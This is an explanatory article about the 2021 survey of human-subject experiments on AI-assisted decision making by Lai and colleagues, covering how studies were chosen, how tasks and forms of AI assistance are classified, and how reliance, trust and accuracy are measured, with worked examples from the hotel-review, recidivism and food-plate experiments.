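# "Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making": the 2021 survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions

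## What the survey is and how its studies were chosen

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* is a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with help from an AI system. Vivian Lai, Chacha Chen, Q. Vera Liao, Alison Smith-Renner and Chenhao Tan released it as a preprint in December 2021. A revised version appeared in June 2023 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The authors catalogued the decisions participants faced, the help the AI gave and what the researchers measured. They concluded that the findings do not form a body of knowledge because these design choices vary widely and researchers rarely justify them.

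### What happens in such an experiment

In a typical study, published by Lai and Tan in 2019, participants read hotel reviews and decide whether each one is genuine or fake. Some participants see only the review. Others also see a machine learning model's prediction, the words that counted most towards it, or a statement of the model's usual accuracy. The researchers then score each answer against the ground truth, meaning the recorded correct answer. Without help, people do little better at this task than guessing.

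In human-AI decision making, a person makes the final decision after seeing a prediction or other help from an AI system. A human-subject study is an experiment that measures how recruited people behave or what they report. The recruits are often crowdsourcing workers, who do short online tasks for pay, even when a judge or doctor would normally make the decision being studied.

Researchers study people using the model, although testing the model alone would be much cheaper, because courts and hospitals often do not want to automate their decisions fully, for safety, ethical and legal reasons, and because a model's accuracy does not determine the accuracy of the person using it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Someone who always accepts its advice also gets 80. Someone who rejects the advice in 8 of the 80 cases where it was right must also reject it in 8 of the 20 cases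 where it was wrong to match the model. Whether people can do that depends on what they know, what the system shows them and how much effort they make, and a test of the model alone measures none of these.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, uses "complementarity" to mean that a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. According to the article, the conditions for complementarity are among the things researchers still have to work out.

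### The authors and their complaint

In 2021 Lai was at the University of Colorado Boulder, Chen and Tan were at the University of Chicago, Liao was at Microsoft Research, and Smith-Renner was at Dataminr, a company that sells real-time alerts. Tan moved to Chicago that January, according to the university's *Assistant Professor Chenhao Tan Receives Sloan Research Fellowship*. Tan does this research in the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which works on AI for important decisions in fields such as medicine and law.

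In a University of Chicago profile, *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*, Tan objects to systems in which people merely confirm an AI's yes-or-no decisions or supply it with training data. Tan would prefer an AI that makes explainable suggestions, on matters such as bail or medical treatment, for people to combine with their own expertise and values. In the abstract of a later talk, *Human-centered AI* (2024), Tan compares the human to a puzzle piece whose shape the builders of AI need to know. The survey belongs to the same programme, since builders would need experiments on people to learn that shape.

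By 2021 researchers had run many experiments, but the results were hard to reconcile. The survey includes both a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, which reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

Lai and colleagues name three obstacles to coherent knowledge about human-AI decision making. Researchers use unrelated tasks in their experiments, and often pick a task because a public dataset exists for it. They study only one or a few features of AI assistance at a time, so researchers know little about how the features work in combination. Their methods are also immature. Teams write their own questionnaires, often don't publish them, and sometimes measure different things under the same name.

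The complaint also applies to the authors' own earlier work. At least eight of the studies they catalogue, including the hotel review experiment, have one of the five as an author.

### How they chose the studies

A paper had to meet three conditions. It had to report an evaluative human-subject study, which ruled out purely exploratory work, such as interviews about what future users need. It had to concern a decision task, which ruled out games, co-creation (such as writing a story with a machine) and work in which people debug or improve a model. And it had to focus on the people who make the decision, which ruled out full automation and studies of other groups that an AI system affects.

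The survey applies the third condition loosely. It includes sixteen papers that did not study the AI's prediction as a form of help. In some of these, participants saw an explanation and had to guess what the model would predict. In another, by Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt, participants read about a system's training data and judged whether the system was fair and trustworthy. The survey includes such papers because they bear on how a decision maker would perceive an AI system. As a result, a fair part of the catalogue is about how people perceive or understand a model and involves no assisted decision of the kind in the hotel review task.

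The authors searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of computer science conferences that publish this kind of work, then followed citations to further papers. They found over 130 papers and, after closer reading, kept over 80 that met the three conditions. They coded these in two rounds, recording each paper's task, kind of AI help and measures, and grouping these details into categories.

The preprint's tables of models, forms of assistance and measures together cite 81 works. Of these, 22 come from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and 13 from IUI, a smaller conference on intelligent user interfaces. Twelve of the 81 appeared before 2018, the oldest in 2009, so they fall outside the years of the conference search.

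### What the method can support

The authors did not search medical, psychology or management journals systematically. They found some well-known papers in those journals through citations, including ones on people avoiding or preferring algorithms. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on doctors for years, but only one of the 81 works comes from a medical journal. It is a study by Amirhossein Kiani and colleagues of an AI assistant for classifying liver cancer in tissue samples.

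Where the survey searched matters because several of its findings are about how common something is. Lai and colleagues observe that participants are seldom experts, and that more of the studies used simple models than deep learning (large neural networks). Also searching radiology and pathology journals, where the participants are usually clinicians and the models usually read images, might well have changed both findings. The finding that researchers share no common measures looks safer, since more journals would most likely have added more measures. The search ended about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the survey covers classifiers, recommenders and risk scores but no general-purpose chatbots.

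The coding is harder to check. When several people sort papers into categories, they commonly sort some of them independently and report how often they agreed. Lai and colleagues report no such score, and an inconsistency in the preprint suggests that one would have been useful. Where the preprint discusses accuracy as a measure of decision quality, the text cites 15 papers and the accompanying table lists 27, but only eight appear in both. The text may only have been meant to give examples, but seven of the papers it cites are missing from the table's entry for accuracy. The broad categories do not depend on details like this, but anyone counting how many studies used a given measure would need to check the papers themselves.

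A larger limit is that Lai and colleagues do not pool effect sizes across experiments, as a meta-analysis would. An effect size measures how much a treatment changed an outcome, such as how many more fake reviews people caught when they saw highlighted words. Without pooling these, the survey can establish what researchers have tried, which combinations nobody has tried, and where experiments differ in design, but not whether explanations improve decisions or by how much.

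The survey's tables provide a plausible reason why the two papers on attitudes to algorithms have different findings. The tables list Dietvorst and colleagues as measuring whether participants chose to use the model, while Logg and colleagues measured how much weight participants gave to its advice. A person could easily refuse to hand a forecast over to an algorithm and still adjust their own forecast towards the algorithm's number. Testing this explanation would require an experiment with both measures.

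### Two versions and two totals

The authors shortened the survey for FAccT and gave it a new subtitle. The conference took place in Chicago from 12 to 15 June 2023, according to *FAccT 2023*, a listing in the computer science bibliography dblp. The US National Science Foundation, which sponsored the work, lists the paper at pages 1369 to 1385 of the proceedings.

| | Preprint, December 2021 | FAccT paper, June 2023 |
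|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | A Survey of Empirical Studies | An Overview of Design Space in Empirical Human-Subject Studies |
| Author order | Lai, Chen, Liao, Smith-Renner, Tan | Lai, Chen, Smith-Renner, Liao, Tan |
| Length | More than 30 pages, 156 references | 17 pages, 112 references |
| Scope, from the abstract | Decision tasks; AI models and AI assistance elements; evaluation metrics | Decision tasks; AI assistance elements; evaluation metrics |
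| Number of papers, from the abstract | Over 100 | Over 100 |

The new subtitle describes the work better because the authors surveyed design. The scope changed only slightly, in that the abstract no longer presents models as a separate topic.

The number of papers surveyed is unclear in both versions. In the preprint, it is more than 100 in the abstract and closing summary but over 80 in the methods section. The three tables list 81 works, which fits the lower figure. The 2023 paper still cites 77 of them, and its other 35 references include public datasets, a patent, a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling and classic papers on psychological measurement. Unless the authors coded studies they do not cite, "over 100" cannot be the number of experiments in the 2023 version either. It may count everything they read closely or drew on. "About 80" is the better figure for the set of studies behind the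 taxonomy.

The revision also partly fixed another inconsistency. The authors exclude co-creation, but the preprint's table of model types includes two creative-writing systems, one that helps people write slogans and stories (Tan co-authored that study) and one that composes poetry with its user. The 2023 references no longer include either of these studies, or two others on hiring and recidivism (reoffending).

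The preprint's task table lists chess and a word-guessing game despite the exclusion of gaming, and the 2023 paper still cites both studies. Including chess is easy enough to defend, because a player who gets a suggested move with a reason and then chooses what to play is making an assisted decision, much like the reader of hotel reviews. Word guessing is harder to defend, because the study is about how people come to understand an AI partner in a cooperative game, and the game is the whole task. The authors seem to have applied their rule by judgement, and another team with the same three conditions would probably have chosen somewhat different studies.

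## Decision tasks and forms of AI assistance

### The hotel review experiment

The hotel review experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, used an existing collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowdsourcing workers had written the other half as fakes. Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the reviews and kept the remaining 320 for the experiment. The model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts "genuine" or "deceptive" based on the total. It was right on 87% of the 320 reviews.

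Each of the nine main versions of the experiment had 80 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and nobody could take part twice. Participants practised on three reviews, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 20 more. They earned a dollar plus two cents per correct answer, for about 11 minutes' work. Lai and Tan recorded how often participants were right and how often those shown the model's prediction followed it.

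| What participants saw besides the review | Correct answers | Predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 54.4% | – |
| Ten most heavily weighted words, in one colour | 55.9% | – |
| The same ten words, darker for heavier weights | 57.6% | – |
| Prediction | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Prediction and randomly highlighted words | 69.3% | 73.4% |
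| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% | – |

Explanations helped little when participants didn't see the prediction. One likely reason is that participants saw which words had heavy weights but not whether each word pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive", since that would have given the prediction away. One participant worked out the direction from a practice review that was fake and had the word "my" highlighted many times.

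The random highlights carried no information about the review, yet they produced about 70% of the improvement that the real shading did, presumably by making the prediction more persuasive. A false statement that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, had a similar effect. Participants followed 74.5% of the model's predictions when they saw this statement, compared with 64.4% when they saw no accuracy figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants followed 66.8%.

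Participants gave more correct answers when they followed the model more often, because the model was much better at the task than they were. If people had been right 70% of the time and the model 60%, persuading them to follow it more often would probably have made them less accurate. The shading also didn't clearly help people notice the model's mistakes. With shaded words, they followed 79.4% of its correct predictions and 74.1% of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows only that explanations can improve decisions when people would do well to defer to the model.

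### What participants decide

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* groups decision tasks into nine domains and roughly indicates the stakes in most of them.

| Domain | Examples | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Law and civic | Predicting reoffending; screening reports of child maltreatment | Mostly high |
| Medicine and healthcare | Diagnosing balance disorders; annotating clinical notes | Mostly high |
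| Finance and business | Approving loans; forecasting sales | Mostly high |
| Education | Predicting grades; admitting students | Mostly high |
| Leisure | Choosing music; playing chess | Mostly low |
| Professional | Deciding on promotions; sorting email by topic | Mixed |
| Artificial | Predicting what invented aliens like to eat; counting jellybeans in a picture | Mostly low |
| Generic | Recognising objects in images; judging whether a film review is positive | Depends on the use |
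| Others | Spotting fake hotel reviews; estimating a person's weight from a photo | Not rated |

"Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" points out that a task's domain is a poor guide to whether findings from it apply to other tasks. Diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes are both medical tasks but have little else in common.

Tasks with the same name can involve different predictions. Recidivism prediction usually means a yes-or-no forecast of whether someone will be rearrested within two years. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 crowdsourcing workers each read descriptions of 25 defendants. They estimated how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. This task differs from the usual one in the event predicted, the period covered and the form of the answer.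 The survey notes the difference in scale but mistakenly lists this experiment among those about rearrest for a violent crime within two years.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked crowdsourcing workers for both a likelihood and a yes-or-no forecast of rearrest. Participants often predicted a rearrest when they put its likelihood well below 50%. Researchers therefore cannot assume that "yes" means "over 50%", although Green and Chen used that cut-off to calculate how often participants wrongly expected a violation.

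In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants moved their likelihoods substantially towards the model's estimate after seeing it, but rarely changed a yes-or-no forecast to match. The model would therefore have seemed to influence people a good deal in a study that collected only likelihoods, but hardly at all in one that collected only yes-or-no answers. Fogliato and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they showed the model's risk estimate without a yes-or-no prediction.

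Green and Chen also found that the model's advice raised risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their participants read about people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted rearrest within three years, whereas Green and Chen's read about people awaiting trial in large counties across the United States. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, they can't show which difference accounts for the conflicting results.

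### Four ways in which tasks differ

To make comparisons easier, "Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" proposes describing every task by its risk, its subjectivity, the expertise it requires, and whether the AI emulates people or discovers things they miss.

Risk covers what is at stake in the decision, including its effects on society. The survey cites an argument by Alon Jacovi and colleagues that researchers can study trust only where people have something to lose. On that view, what the participants themselves stand to lose also matters. A judge who wrongly releases someone may endanger others, while a participant in Green and Chen's experiment risked at most eight cents per defendant. If such an experiment is called "high-stakes", the term refers only to the decision it imitates.

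The expertise a task requires limits who can stand in for the real decision maker. Almost anyone can give an opinion on a hotel review, but crowdsourcing workers may respond to advice about a scan quite differently from radiologists. Knowledge of machine learning matters too, because a doctor who knows a great deal about cancer may still misread a confidence score. Experts may also consider factors that the experimental task leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues found that real judicial decisions depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the likelihood of rearrest, but their participants had to forecast only rearrest.

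Researchers can score answers for accuracy when a question has a correct answer, at least in hindsight, such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. Accuracy is not a suitable measure for subjective questions, such as whether a song recommendation is good, because the answer depends on the listener. Researchers can substitute an objective question, such as which film will earn the most at the box office, but they then have to assume that they can learn something from the answer about the choice they set out to study.

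Emulation and discovery tasks differ in where the ground truth comes from. In an emulation task it comes from human judgement, so the AI is imitating people. In a discovery task it comes from events outside human judgement, so the AI may find patterns that people miss. According to the survey, a doctor who decides whether a heart rate is abnormal by existing standards is doing an emulation task, while identifying prostate cancer from an MRI scan is a discovery task because the answer is a biological fact. Detecting fake hotel reviews is also a discovery task, since whether a review is fake does not depend on what its readers think.

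"Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" considers emulation tasks a poor choice for studying assistance because people already do them well, and any improvement may only mean that crowdsourcing workers made fewer careless mistakes. This argument is persuasive for recognising a horse in a photograph but less so for the clinical notes task. The right annotation in that task is presumably the one a trained annotator would choose, but good suggestions could still save the annotator time.

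A difficulty specific to discovery tasks is that people struggle to tell a real but surprising pattern from a coincidence in the data. The follow-up paper *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) takes its title from this kind of puzzle. A participant who learns that a certain word suggests a review is fake cannot know whether this is true of fake reviews in general or only of the ones that crowdsourcing workers wrote for this collection.

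The survey doesn't claim that its four dimensions are complete, and the hotel review results suggest that they omit something important: how much better or worse the model is than the people using it. The survey warns that findings from tasks people find hard may not apply where people outperform the AI, but it doesn't make this a separate dimension. Lai and Tan had already suggested that the model's performance and people's prior intuitions would probably matter when comparing tasks. The model's performance would be easy to report, as most experiments could measure people and the model separately.

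### What kind of model gives the advice

The survey divides models into three types. Its preprint lists 36 works that used simpler models (such as linear models and decision trees), 20 that used deep learning, and 11 Wizard of Oz studies, in which researchers wrote the supposed AI output by hand. A few works appear under more than one type.

Simpler models can match deep learning when the data consist of a few well-defined facts about each case, and they are easier to build and explain. The weights of a linear model, like the one in the hotel review experiment, show exactly how it reached its prediction. Deep learning models usually do better on images and text, but researchers have to approximate their reasoning with a separate method, and the approximation may be wrong. Some deep learning models also produce confidence scores that are higher than their accuracy justifies. Findings about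 explanations of a linear model may therefore not apply to a deep one, and Lai and Tan acknowledge that explanations of more complex models could be even harder for people to interpret.

Wizard of Oz studies give researchers the most control, because they can decide how often the "AI" is wrong, which mistakes it makes and how it explains itself, without building a model. But real models make mistakes that are hard to imitate convincingly, so people may react differently to invented mistakes than to real ones.

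### What help the AI gives

The authors also sort assistance elements, meaning anything the system offers the decision maker, into four groups:

- **Predictions.** These can be a yes or no, a category or a number, sometimes with alternatives.
- **Information about a prediction.** Examples are a confidence score or an explanation of this particular case.
- **Information about the model and its training data.** Examples are its usual accuracy, a general account of how it works or a description of the people in its data.
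- **Workflow and user control.** This group includes when the prediction appears, whether people get training first and whether they can correct or overrule the system.

The hotel review experiment used the first three groups. The label "deceptive" is a prediction, the shaded words and similar reviews are information about a prediction, and the 87% figure is information about the model. The workflow, including the three practice reviews, was much the same throughout. Lai and colleagues changed it in their follow-up by having participants first work through tutorials on the patterns the model had found.

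Experiments also differed in their workflow and in how much control people had over the AI. In some, researchers made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, let them overrule its division of food between students, or gave them a slider to choose between more false alarms and more missed cases. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that people understood a university admissions algorithm better when they could explore it interactively, but they also took longer.

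One common idea is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they don't use the AI's answer as a starting point. Fogliato and colleagues compared this with showing the model's estimate from the start. They found no sign that seeing the estimate first drew people towards it. If anything, people who answered first ended up closer to the model. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen had found that answering first made people more accurate, but Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy.

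Explanations vary more than any other form of AI assistance. To see how they differ, suppose a loan officer is considering an applicant who earns $40,000, owes $30,000, has held the same job for eight years and missed two payments last year. The model predicts that the applicant will default.

| Kind of information | What the loan officer might see | About |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A 70% chance of default | This applicant |
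| Local feature importance | The missed payments counted most towards "default", then the debt; the steady job counted slightly against it | This applicant |
| Rule | If someone missed two or more payments and owes more than half their income, predict default | This applicant |
| Similar examples | Four past applicants with similar finances, three of whom defaulted | This applicant |
| Counterfactual explanation | With one missed payment instead of two, the prediction would have been "repay" | This applicant |
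| Natural language explanation | "This person is already struggling to repay existing debts." | This applicant |
| Partial decision boundary | Copies of the application with steadily higher incomes, showing that the prediction changes just above $60,000 | This applicant |
| Global feature importance | Across all applicants, missed payments affect predictions most | The model |
| Presentation of a simple model | The full decision tree, so that the officer can trace any applicant through it | The model |
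| Prototype | The details of a typical applicant who defaulted | The model |
| Training data description | The model learned from one bank's loans between 2012 and 2016 | The model |

Researchers often show a confidence score alongside an explanation, though the two are different. The score helps only if it is reliable, meaning that about seven in ten applicants predicted to default with 70% confidence do default. "Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" found little discussion of whether the scores in these experiments were reliable or whether participants understood them. It found only one recent study of uncertainty in AI predictions of a quantity, such as a house price.

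The counterfactual would help the officer tell the applicant what to change, but it is little help in judging whether the prediction is right. The description of the training data might give the officer more reason to doubt the prediction, for instance if the applicant lives somewhere the bank never lent. Yet researchers have tended to study help with individual decisions more than information about the model as a whole.

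Different methods can also produce the same kind of explanation, such as feature importance. For a deep learning model, LIME changes parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, while SHAP averages how much each feature shifts the prediction when features are added in every possible order. The two can rank the same features differently, so an experiment on feature importance is partly a test of the method used to compute it.

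### Why researchers made these choices, and what the authors would change

According to the survey, predicting recidivism is a popular task partly because the COMPAS dataset is public. The news organisation ProPublica used this data on defendants to investigate a risk score. Hiring has been studied much less, despite public concern about AI in recruitment, because there are few datasets. Several experiments asked participants to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, because a well-known dataset uses that threshold. The survey calls the figure outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Making this guess also doesn't seem to be part of anyone's job.

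New techniques similarly influence which forms of assistance researchers study. When computer scientists invent a way to explain predictions, others test it on people, often without asking what a decision maker in that situation needs. As a result, there are many experiments on explanations and few on workflow or user control, although "Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" cites studies in which workflow and user control strongly affected how people used the AI.

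Most experiments also consist of isolated trials, in which a participant sees a case, decides and moves on to the next. Someone using an AI system at work would normally get an introduction to it, use it for months, learn where it tends to fail and have other things to do at the same time. Fogliato and colleagues' participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each case. The format may even create some of the behaviour that researchers observe. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that long series of decisions could make people complacent.

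"Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" acknowledges good reasons for some of these compromises. Experts are hard to recruit. Artificial tasks, such as deciding what aliens would eat, are easy for anyone to understand and let researchers rule out other influences, such as prior opinions. Simulated models spare researchers the work of building real ones. Lai and Tan argue that crowdsourcing workers represent ordinary decision makers better than machine learning experts would. Green and Chen present their results as behaviours to look for in judges, not as evidence of what judges do.

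Realistic tasks with lay participants are harder to defend than openly artificial ones. Crowdsourcing workers have views about crime that researchers can't control, and they aren't judges, so a recidivism experiment can lose the advantages of an artificial task without gaining much realism. But it does let researchers study problems such as racial bias, which would not arise in a task about aliens.

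The survey recommends that researchers explain why a task suits their question, describe it in terms such as the four dimensions, and include this description when they release a new dataset. It also recommends creating datasets for the decisions the field needs to understand. The first recommendation would take almost no effort to follow, and Lai and Tan had already partly done so. They explained that they chose fake reviews because deception online is widespread, people are bad at detecting it and full automation would be undesirable. They also warned that their results might not generalise.

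The recommendations on assistance are more demanding. "Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making" calls for a framework that starts from what decision makers need, more experiments that begin with a task and then look for suitable help, and long-term studies in real workplaces. It suggests preliminary research with users to identify decision makers' needs. But the survey excluded purely exploratory studies of this kind, so it cannot show how much of that research already existed.

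## How the studies measure success, trust and understanding

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* sorts the measures used in experiments by whether they concern the decision or the AI, and by whether they are objective or subjective. Objective measures record what participants do, such as how many answers they get right. Subjective measures rely on what participants report, often by having them rate a statement like "I trust this AI" from 1 to 5.

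| What researchers evaluate | Objective examples | Subjective examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: quality | Accuracy; rate of false alarms | Confidence in one's own decisions |
| Decision: speed | Time taken; number of items labelled | None found |
| Decision: satisfaction and mental effort | Number of words in written feedback | Frustration; mental demand |
| AI: understanding | Predicting the model's output on new cases; a quiz | Self-rated understanding |
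| AI: trust and reliance | How often people accept its advice | Self-rated trust; willingness to use it |
| AI: fairness | Whether people follow unfair recommendations | Ratings of its fairness |
| AI: satisfaction and usability | Time spent using it | Helpfulness; ease of use |

Only one study gauged satisfaction by counting the words of feedback participants wrote, and only one used time spent with the system. Both measures are hard to interpret, since an annoyed participant may write a long complaint and a confusing system may take longer to use.

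Objective and subjective measures of the same thing can also disagree, as when people believe they understand a model much better than a test shows. A study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues combined the two by multiplying the correctness of each quiz answer by the participant's confidence in it, so a confident right answer counted for more than a hesitant one.

### Following the AI and being right

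Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. The preprint lists 15 works that measured how often people accepted the AI's suggestions, but only four that measured over-reliance and three that measured under-reliance.

To see why the difference matters, suppose again that an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Person A follows it on 76 of the 80 cases it gets right and 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. Person B follows it on 70 of the 80 and 6 of the 20.

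| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 76 + 15 = 91% | 70 + 6 = 76% |
| Accuracy | 76 + 5 = 81% | 70 + 14 = 84% |
| Over-reliance | 15 of 20 = 75% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 10 of 80 = 12.5% |

If A and B had seen different explanations, a researcher who measured success by agreement would recommend A's, while one who measured it by accuracy would recommend B's.

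Accuracy alone would still understate how much better B is at spotting bad advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out which accuracies are possible at each level of agreement with the AI. With this AI, A, who rejects nine recommendations, could score from 71% to 89%, depending on which nine. B, who rejects 24, could score from 56% to 96%. If each rejected the same number of recommendations at random, A would average about 75% and B about 66%. A therefore beats chance by about 6 percentage points and B by about 18, although their accuracies differ by only three.

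Studies define these terms differently. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often than the AI is right. By that definition, A over-relies and B under-relies, but the case-by-case figures in the table show that both people do some of each.

None of these figures shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Suppose B had first answered every case alone, getting right 60 of the 80 cases the AI got right and 14 of the 20 it got wrong. B's six cases of "over-reliance" could then all be mistakes B made before seeing the AI's advice. To separate these from mistakes the AI caused, some researchers use two measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they correct, counting only cases where the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers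 that they keep, counting only cases where the advice is wrong. If B never abandoned a right answer, B would score 10 out of 20 on relative AI reliance and 14 out of 14 on relative self-reliance.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively. Ten judged reliance from final decisions alone, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers another standard, a rational decision maker facing the same task.

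To measure whether advice changes people's minds, researchers must ask them to answer before they see it, which alters the workflow under study. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such first step, and that people may cling to their initial answer. To learn how a system will perform where the advice appears immediately, researchers may therefore have to accept the less informative measure.

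### Scoring probability forecasts

Accuracy is a crude measure when participants give probabilities, as they did in Green and Chen's experiments on defendants. With a cut-off of 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% count as equally right if the event happens. The Brier score instead uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

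Lai and colleagues print the formula as 1 − (prediction − outcome)². The usual form omits the "1 −" and is just the squared error. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, uses the negative of that error as a reward for training a forecasting model. For a forecast of 0.7 when the event happens, the usual score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while the survey's version gives 0.91. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.51. Both versions rank forecasts in the same order, but a lower score is better in the usual form and a higher one in the survey's, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version the researchers used.

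Under either version, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they report 1.

### An experiment in which the measure changed the winner

The preprint lists 13 works that measure understanding by having participants predict the model's output. This is a proxy task: it stands in for the decision people would actually make with the system's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a task gives the same results as the real one.

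Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong on six of the 24. It explained itself either by showing four plates it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case, the similar plates revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

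In the proxy experiment, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 183, excluding those who failed checks such as naming the colour of the sky. In the decision experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people analysed, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who received explanations saw similar plates in one half of the session and ingredients in the other.

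| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
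| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants in the proxy task trusted and preferred the similar plates, while those making real decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient list. But people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredient list, so a designer who relied on the preferences of users making real decisions would have picked the version that misled them more often. Because the question had only two answers, the last row of the table implies over-reliance of 52% with ingredients and 37% with similar plates.

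Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so it would not have settled the matter either. Participants got 46% right with no help, 68% with only a recommendation and 74% with an explanation as well. The AI alone got 75% right, so people given explanations did about as well as the AI but no better.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the results. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient list as more demanding. People making their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. They may also take a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

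A third study, in which 11 people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, fits this account. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations more closely. But the group was small and mostly graduate students, so their preference could have other causes.

The two online experiments also differed in more than the question participants were asked. For example, the explanations in the proxy task did not reveal the AI's recommendation. The differences in trust were also small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. Their work is good evidence that a popular explanation can be the worse one, but they tested only two explanations of one simulated AI, so how often this happens remains unknown.

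### Trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour

According to Lai and colleagues, researchers have measured trust with a single question, with longer questionnaires, with ratings of the AI's capability, benevolence and integrity, with people's willingness to use it, and with how often they follow its advice.

Treating reliance as trust is a particular problem because trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on workload, time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement. Person A's 91% agreement could come from trust, haste or reaching the same answers independently. The survey's grid puts trust and reliance in the same row because Lai and colleagues classified measures by what each study's researchers said they were measuring.

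An independent review of trust experiments reached similar conclusions two months before the survey's preprint. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, examined 83 papers, including studies of robots and automated vehicles. Only 22 defined trust, using 11 definitions in total. The most common, from John Lee and Katrina See, is "an attitude that an agent will achieve an individual's goal" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

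Like Jacovi and colleagues, Vereschak and colleagues argue that trust requires vulnerability. They add that it requires positive expectations and does not always lead to action. A patient may trust a doctor's advice but be unable to afford the treatment, or may follow the advice without trust because there is no alternative. If nothing were at stake, they would call the patient's attitude confidence rather than trust. Only three of the 11 definitions mentioned vulnerability, and 12 studies gave participants nothing to lose, not even in a fictional scenario. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, such as money or a tedious delay after a wrong answer.

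This criticism is stronger than the one about inconsistent wording. If trust requires vulnerability, an experiment in which participants have no stake in the outcome cannot measure it, even with a validated questionnaire. Whether this disqualifies a particular study depends on accepting that definition, but readers cannot judge if the researchers never define trust.

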